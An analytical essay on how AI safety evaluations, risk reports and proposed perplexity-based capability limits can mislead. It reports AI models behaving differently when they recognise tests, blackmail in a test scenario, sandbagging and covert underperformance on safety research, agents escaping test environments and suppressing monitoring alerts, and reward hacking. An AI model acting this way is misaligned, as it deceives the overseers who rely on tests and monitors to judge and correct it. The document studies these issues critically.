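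The same thing happens in tests of what a model can do. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in only a few of its attempts, so a tester who ran it once would probably have seen it fail.

Few attempts also make a perfect record less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 300 trials. To find the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the chance of 300 clean trials to 5%:

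(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true failure rate could be about 1%. Over a million uses, that would be up to 10,000 failures. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials:

- 30 clean trials: a failure rate of up to about 10%
- 300 clean trials: up to about 1%
- 3,000 clean trials: up to about 0.1%

This again assumes that the trials are independent, and also that they resemble the way people will use the model. Three hundred versions of one scenario provide far less evidence than 300 different scenarios.

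OpenAI's 0% result means that GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. If it misbehaved as often as Sol, it would have only a 0.14% chance of getting through even ten trials without misbehaving (0.52^10). But ten clean trials would also be compatible with a failure rate of 26%, so readers need to know the number of trials before they can take "0%" to mean "never".

Researchers often don't report this kind of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues found that the safety benchmarks they reviewed typically report a single figure without a confidence interval. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Organisations also differ in how many attempts they allow, what kind of attacker they assume and who judges the answers.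 *EvalSafetyGap* avoids comparing figures across studies when such differences change what the figures measure.

### AILuminate and its moving reference

A standard test is supposed to remove these choices. AILuminate, from the association MLCommons, is one of the most serious attempts at a standard safety test for chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its first full version.

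MLCommons is a non-profit that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI hardware and software, and its board includes people from universities and from large and small companies. It built AILuminate with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean non-profit. Anyone could join the working group, which consisted mostly of researchers and engineers and made design decisions by consensus. Ghosh and colleagues include employees of Nvidia, Meta, Google, Intel and Qualcomm, and academics from universities such as Stanford and Oxford. One of the three chairs works for Google and the other two work at universities. Ghosh and colleagues list the lack of a public comment period among the limitations.

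The test sends a chatbot thousands of prompts designed to draw out bad answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Several AI models then judge whether each answer breaks the rules. The share of unsafe answers determines the grade, mostly by comparison with a reference:

| Grade | What a chatbot needs |
| --- | --- |
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe answers |
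| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times, but less than 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times the reference's rate or more |

MLCommons bases the reference on models that anyone can download with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It takes the two that do best on the test and uses the worse score.

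Only "Excellent" is an absolute standard. All the other grades can change without any change in the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 2.4% of the prompts, year after year, while small open models improve:

| Reference's unsafe answers | Ratio | The chatbot's grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0% | 1.2 | Good |
| 1.2% | 2.0 | Fair |
| 0.8% | 3.0 | Poor |

MLCommons wants this to happen, and Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and so raise expectations for everyone. The baseline for uplift moves in the opposite direction, because each new dangerous model makes the next one look more acceptable. A company also cannot lower the MLCommons reference by releasing a carelessly made small model, because only the two best models count.

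A grade means little without its date, because a "Good" from 2025 and a "Good" from a later version may stand for quite different rates of unsafe answers. The rule also guarantees that at least two small open models get "Good" or better, however badly they behave. The best two would get it even if they gave unsafe answers to 20% of the prompts. A buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe enough needs the percentage of unsafe answers as well as the grade.

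### Who grades, and how the results become one figure

MLCommons uses AI models as judges because there are too many answers for people to read, though people check a small sample. It uses several models, partly so that no single developer's judge can favour that developer's own chatbots. It keeps the exact models secret because a company that had them could use them to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without the chatbot being perfectly safe.

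The judges make mistakes, and MLCommons tuned them to err on the side of calling answers unsafe. This bias does not fully cancel out when a chatbot's score is divided by the reference's, although Ghosh and colleagues say it matters less than it seems because both scores share it. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers and 1% of the reference's are unsafe. The ratio is 2, so the correct grade is "Fair". If the judges also wrongly flag 2% of the safe answers from each, the measured rates are about 4% and 3%. The ratio falls to 1.33, and the chatbot gets "Good".

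These error rates are invented, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error around a result can span more than one grade. When it does, the grade depends on whether the judges' errors raised or lowered the result.

A model can also learn to produce what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at this and calls the model "pretty misaligned". The same article quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported that Astra scored 37.6% for "alignment" on one benchmark, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and kept personal data private. Both observations may well be accurate, because a model can protect patients' records and still be careless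 about what its user asked for. A single alignment score therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains.

AILuminate's overall grade has a similar weakness, because it pools the answers from all 12 categories. In a test with 100 prompts per category, one chatbot might give a single unsafe answer in every category, while another gives 12 unsafe answers about weapons of mass destruction and none about anything else. Both would have an overall unsafe-answer rate of 1%. The separate category grades would show the difference, but a reader may look only at the overall grade. Within a category, a vague hint and a complete set of instructions each count as one unsafe answer. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between levels of severity, and that 14 of those 36 give a principled reason for the levels they chose.

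AILuminate also tests only one reply to each prompt, with no follow-up. Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert attacker who adapted to a particular model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. The grades are therefore useful for judging how a chatbot handles fairly simple misuse, but they shouldn't reassure anyone about attacks by a determined expert.

### What carmakers did with a fixed test

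Carmakers in Europe had a fixed test for decades and learned to do well on it. Until 2017, a new car's official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions came from the New European Driving Cycle, a gentle 20-minute programme driven on rollers in a laboratory. The rules allowed a carmaker to start with a fully charged battery, run the test in a warm room and declare a result up to 4% lower than the one it had measured.

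The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with fuel records from hundreds of thousands of cars. In 2001 the average car emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory. By 2015 it emitted about 42% more.

The growth of the gap is more revealing than its size. A test that was only unrealistic would understate every year's emissions by a similar percentage, and buyers could learn to add 10%. A growing gap makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose the official figure for a typical car fell from 170 grams per kilometre to 120 over those years, a cut of 29%. Its emissions on the road would have fallen from 185 grams to 170, a cut of 8%.

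Carmakers had more and more to gain from a low figure, since governments used it to set car taxes and the EU used it to set limits on each company's sales. Part of the gap had other causes, such as the spread of air conditioning, which the test left switched off. From 2017, the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test and road tests for some other pollutants.

Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the high emissions when they drove the cars with portable measuring equipment. American regulators made the case public in 2015, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty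 to criminal charges in 2017.

The rules allowed warming the laboratory, but Volkswagen's software was fraud, because American law forbade such "defeat devices" and the company hid it from regulators. A new laboratory test alone might not have caught Volkswagen, which could have programmed the software to recognise that test too. Measuring the cars on the road worked because the software could not detect that they were being tested.

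### When the model recognises the test

Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported on an invented scenario in which its model Claude Opus 4 had the opportunity to blackmail someone. The model did so in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test.

The difference is large enough to cast doubt on any reassuring result from a test the model could easily recognise. It doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, since what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its actions. Models also change quickly, so neither rate is a reliable guide to how a newer model would behave.

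The resemblance to Volkswagen is only partial, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive regulators. An AI model can learn to behave differently when tested even if its developer never intended it. Developers could also build a defeat device on purpose. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that people can program a model to underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. A developer who secretly did this to stay below a threshold would be committing the same sort of fraud as Volkswagen.

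A model may also underperform for reasons that have nothing to do with tests. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that OpenAI's model did worse work on safety research without admitting it. The behaviour is worrying, but it does not show that the model had recognised a test or that OpenAI wanted the result.

A company is directly responsible for how hard it tries to draw out a model's abilities. A model may also hold back without the company intending it, but once the company has evidence of this, it chooses whether to keep presenting the score as a measure of what the model can do.

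## What can a safety report leave out and still comply?

The rules in California, New York and the EU all leave companies a good deal of choice about how much of a model's test results to publish.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Some of the contents are trivial, such as the languages the model supports, but the important ones are summaries of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53. The EU's Code of Practice calls for much more from its signers, but most of it goes only to the regulator.

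| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the public gets | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results | A summarised report, but only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| What the developer may remove | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
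| What only officials get | Summaries of the risk from internal use, and incident reports | The full report, with the developer's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable |
| Who checks | Nobody before release, but the Attorney General can sue afterwards | The EU's AI Office, which does not have to approve a release |

SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for a summary. Suppose a developer runs 12 tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the model beats human experts on two of them. "The model performed below expert level on most of our biology tests" is a true summary. The law does not require the developer to name the two tests, give the scores or say how many attempts the model was allowed.

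If those two tests mattered most, the sentence might break SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and outsiders could hardly challenge the summary without knowing about the tests.

A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. It doesn't have to say whether the missing passages would change a reader's conclusion. Evaluators sometimes do say this, which is more useful to a reader than a list of reasons for redacting. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

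A developer can also shorten its report by narrowing its framework, because SB 53 requires reporting only on assessments made under the framework. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises the compliance framework as weaker, with no binding provisions on internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. That is a fair reason not to make its more ambitious promises legally enforceable, but readers then need to know which document a report follows.

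### "No evidence", "ruled out" and "cannot rule out"

"We found no evidence that the model can do this" describes a search, and its value depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A quick test would reveal the ability 40% of the time and a thorough one 95% of the time, and neither gives false alarms. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability anyway is:

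- After the quick test: (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) = 20%
- After the thorough test: (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) = 2%

Both developers can truthfully report that they found no evidence, but only the second has come close to ruling the ability out.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on evidence of this weaker kind. It argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, and cited an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

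Few reports claim to have ruled out a danger completely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes fairly close when it calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) Anthropic supports this with four arguments, two concluding that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

Four modest arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 1 and each argument divides them by four. One argument leaves odds of 1 to 4, a chance of 20%. Four independent arguments leave odds of 1 to 256, or 0.4%. But if all four depend on tests that a misaligned model could recognise and pass, together they provide little more evidence than one, and the chance stays near 20%. The report's listed limitations include the possibility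 that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In June, METR (2026) reached a "cannot rule out" result when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR reported that these tasks could not establish a limit. It still judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the results fitted the existing trend and Anthropic had shared some further evidence. METR reported both findings honestly, but a company that quoted only the second would make the tests sound more conclusive than they were.

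Any of these wordings would comply with SB 53, which requires developers to report results but doesn't require a particular result. The consequences of the wording depend on the developer's framework. If the framework requires safeguards unless the developer can rule an ability out, the developer has to prove that the model is safe enough without them. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. If the framework requires safeguards only once a test has found the ability, the developer can avoid them by using a weak test.

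The EU Code requires developers to justify why the risks are acceptable and say what would make that justification fail. But developers submit this justification to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

### METR's review of the August report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", though it said the evidence might still support the lower rating. The report covered models that existed on 15 July 2026, including one that Anthropic used only internally.

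In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but none to the conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Their conclusion may therefore not hold for the next model. Had it rested mainly on good safeguards, it would have given more reason to expect the risk to stay low as models improve.

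Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, Anthropic might have rated the risk "low" even if its models had been more dangerous, so the rating on its own is weak evidence of safety.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what the monitoring missed could help someone evade it. But the omission made the monitoring look better than it was, and readers of the public version had no way to know this until METR told them.

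By then Anthropic had announced that it would give independent evaluators more access. For its next review, METR received a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

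Greater access also led to more redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its competitors could use the confidential details to move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The October review had no redactions, but METR had seen much less when it wrote that one.

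### Tests that companies keep to themselves

Some tests never reach a safety report. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia. The industry participants said safety evaluations inform important company decisions but do not include published benchmarks. Companies instead use red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, along with user logs and feedback. They keep adapting these internal tests and rarely share them.

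The participants knew little about what happened to their benchmarks. One had published a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but did not know whether any developer had adopted it. Four of the five had never updated theirs and had no plans to. Another participant thought that corporations often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign".

Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues recruited their participants through professional contacts and social media, and the participants mostly worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Tests for hacking or biological weapons may affect company decisions more than tests on those subjects do. But an earlier interview study of benchmark users, which Li and colleagues cite, also found that practitioners preferred internal tools and rarely shared them.

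If the pattern is general, the benchmark scores in a safety report may have had little influence on the decision to release the model. SB 53 partly fixes this, but the summaries it requires cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer could leave out worrying internal results on how its chatbot treats suicidal users.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. He sued under two laws that are not specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. No court had ruled on his allegations by early December.

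The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attacks several assurances that it attributes to OpenAI:

- The company had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products, including robust monitoring of its models.
- It tested models in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage.
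- It kept experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight.

The state alleges that these statements misled customers and the public. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Finally, the state accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing protections from models during experiments. This accusation is weaker than it sounds, because testers often have to switch off a model's refusals to find out what it can do. The more serious allegation is that OpenAI did this in an environment it knew to be flawed.

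Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of publicly disclosing only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after acknowledging more than 80 to investigators. The gap could have innocent reasons, such as incidents still under investigation or a narrower definition for public reporting. The state says it cannot tell whether it does, because OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

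*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesperson, said that every major AI lab had found the same problem but that the state seemed to be targeting only one of them. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a fuller version, which adds that OpenAI had notified the affected organisations. Most of this describes what OpenAI did after the attack, whereas the state's deception case depends on what it had promised before.

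Companies besides OpenAI face such claims. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit by four organisations, also names Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies.

Bonta is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation, and California courts have done this in different ways in earlier cases. If the court counted 80 incidents, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000. If it counted a million customers who had seen a misleading promise, it would be $5 billion.

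### Reasons to withhold

Some secrecy protects the public. A precise account of how agents escaped from a test would help attackers, and so would a list of the weapon-making steps a model gets right. Secrecy can also protect the tests. One benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that a test question is valid only while nobody else has seen it, because published questions end up in the training data of later models.

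Redactions of commercial secrets are harder to judge. If Anthropic published what it knows about speeding up AI research, its competitors could move faster, which might leave everyone less time to make the models safe. Anthropic would also lose part of its lead. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision to redact without seeing the redacted evidence.

Candour can also hurt a company whose rivals disclose less. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report went well beyond what the law required. Among other things, it described an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. OpenAI's openness has already been used against it in court. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites the company's own disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts.

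Suppose one company has 20 incidents and discloses 18, while another has 50 and discloses 5. The first looks more than three times as dangerous, though it had fewer than half as many incidents. The first company may well disclose less next year. Companies have good reason to be cautious about this, but lawmakers have even better reason to require the same disclosures from everyone.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes expertise. They propose that outside auditors publish a summary or redacted version of their report and give the full version to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. Investors similarly rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing every invoice.

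But accountants largely agree on how to audit a company. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is still too young for similar audits, with no settled methods and few company claims that anyone could cleanly verify. METR's November assessment supports her point. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. Other experts, who might have read the evidence differently, never saw it.

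No argument for secrecy justifies everything that reports leave out. A developer can keep its test questions private and still publish how many there were, how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether its refusals were turned on. If Anthropic had reported that one person left a survey question blank, it would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker or a competitor.

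## Could one number serve as a shared limit on AI capability?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, but KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that this left open how to measure their speed. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that all developers should track perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and gives OpenAI's own scores for the first time.

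Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Eight days later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's curve, but listed three drawbacks of using the score as a limit.

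### From prediction loss to perplexity

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. To score it, testers give it text it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

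perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the first token a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the loss is (0.693 + 2.079) / 2 = 1.386 and the perplexity is e^1.386 = 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens, so lower scores are better.

OpenAI publishes the loss itself and calls it "log-perplexity". GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual, its perplexity was e^0.99 = 2.69. The other losses below come from a summary of Pachocki's post, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

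| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki links to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | "Further transformative capabilities", not yet known |

The range is narrow, so a small change in how a company measures its loss could matter as much as a new generation of models. The loss has also started falling faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

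### Why the score is attractive

The loss is easy to measure because testers only have to run the model over a fixed text. They don't need to write tasks, grade answers or work out how to get the best from the model. A company can also measure it before the later stages of training, so a limit could cover models that are never released. Developers have tracked the loss for years, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

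It also picks up improvements that compute thresholds miss, because better training methods lower the loss even when compute stays the same. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations in a single training run. California's threshold is 10^26, so a leading model could fall below it unless later training adds enough operations to reach it.

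A lower loss may also be a warning sign in itself. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with a lower loss after pretraining can later do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. This is a correlation, and newer models differ from older ones in other ways, but it gives companies a reason to watch the loss even if the loss is a poor measure of overall ability. Pachocki also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as the loss falls.

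Nobody can tell from the scale which dangers a model will pose. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss on OpenAI's chart.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's first objection is that the loss ignores everything a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own index of overall ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the figures:

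| Model | Loss | Ability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Anthropic chose the index, so these ability scores also depend on a company's convention, but outside evidence supports them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on its own index accelerated around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in those years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little it differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

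Pachocki had already conceded part of this in his post, where he acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. A model that thinks for an hour about a mathematics problem may solve it, but the perplexity test measures how well it predicts the next token immediately. This is presumably one reason he also wants limits based on "other measurements".

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used reasoning models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So if the frontier gained 10 points a year, about 5 of them would continue under a cap. Companies would probably also put more effort into later training once they could not lower perplexity,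 so Ivanov treats halving the pace as the most a cap could achieve. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, even a cap that slowed progress by a third would give safety researchers a useful amount of extra time.

### Whose text and whose tokens?

OpenAI measured its losses on a sample of its own internal source code, and Anthropic used a different text. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

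The choice of text matters because a company that trains heavily on code will look more advanced on code than on novels. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden acceleration in 2026 may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Ivanov's result barely changed when he used web text or a mixture instead of code. This gives some reassurance about trends, but a fixed limit also depends on the measured level.

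Tokens cause a second problem, because each company cuts text into them differently. Take a file of 4,000 characters that two models predict equally well, with a total loss of 800:

- The first company cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, so its loss is 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 per token.
- The second cuts it into 1,250 tokens, so its loss is 800 / 1,250 = 0.64 per token.

Under a limit of 0.68, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue. The numbers are invented, but the second company's position resembles Anthropic's. Manheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit.

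Measuring loss per character easily fixes this, since both losses are then 800 / 4,000 = 0.20. Defenders of OpenAI quickly replied that the company had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens was not hard. Manheim, who also co-wrote the classification of Goodhart's law, answered that a good-faith effort would not leave rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. His complaint is reasonable, though Pachocki's wording did not rule out the adjustment.

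Companies normally want a low loss, but a company close to a cap would want a higher one. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises Kaplan's second objection, that a company could change its training at almost no cost to raise the loss without making the model worse.

One way to game such a limit would be to make the model less confident. A model that gives the right token a probability of 90% every time has a loss of 0.105. If the company flattens the probabilities so that the right token gets 60%, the loss rises to 0.511, though the model's first choice stays the same. The company could sharpen the probabilities again after the test. Doing this secretly would be close to fraud, but a company might also find a training method that had the same effect and a respectable technical purpose.

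Zach Stein-Perlman and Manheim disagreed about how easy such tricks are. In a comment on Manheim's post, Stein-Perlman thought it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Manheim agreed that a company could sabotage its score on a known text, but thought perplexity was harder to game than most of the plausible alternatives.

### A push towards reinforcement learning

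Kaplan's third objection is that companies that obeyed the limit could still improve their models with reinforcement learning, so they would put more money and staff into it. Kaplan thinks this could be the more dangerous route. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, and if the check on those results is faulty, the model can learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

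The admission is more credible because it doesn't flatter Anthropic. But companies moved heavily into reinforcement learning between 2023 and 2025 without a cap pushing them to, so they may do much of what Kaplan fears anyway. His argument is strongest against a limit on perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about, but harder to measure, as METR found in November when it assessed research speed at Anthropic. A company could therefore dispute for months whether it had reached a limit on one of these measures, whereas the loss would at least give a definite figure once everyone had agreed on a text to measure it on.

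### Whom would it favour?

In carbon accounting, the big electricity buyers backed rules that suited what they already bought. The pattern is less clear here. OpenAI's loss has been falling fast, so a limit in the range Pachocki mentions could soon restrain OpenAI itself. He also acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Both facts suggest the proposal is sincere.

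OpenAI could still make progress under a cap, however, because it knows how to improve its models with little change in loss. Between GPT-4o and o3, it raised its score on Anthropic's index by 22 points while loss barely changed. The figures were also good publicity. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took them as evidence that pretraining still brings gains, a view that a company raising money for computers would want people to hold.

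Anthropic also has a reason to object to a strict cap, because it could bind Anthropic early. An uncorrected limit would count Anthropic's tokens against it, and according to the Chinese report by 机器之心, the loss of its unreleased November model had also dropped a long way. Anthropic's interest doesn't weaken the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3, since those losses came from OpenAI.

Companies further behind would probably gain most from a shared limit. A limit just beyond the best current models would not restrain these companies, and they could catch up while the leaders waited.

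### The number, the verifier and the signatories

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. He forecast that new capabilities will appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but he did not propose that range as a limit. Altman and Brockman made the choice harder by asking for limits "relative to people". A loss of 0.70 doesn't correspond to any level of human ability, so somebody would have to decide how the two relate. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could also loosen as confidence in safety methods grows, so somebody would have to decide whose confidence counts.

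It is also unclear who would check the figures. An outsider would need access to an unreleased model as it was before later training, and to a text that the company had not chosen. OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, was more definite about enforcement. It suggested that developers might agree to limit the yearly growth in AI capability, with the backing of an international organisation. It also said that the most advanced projects would probably eventually need an authority that could inspect systems and require audits.

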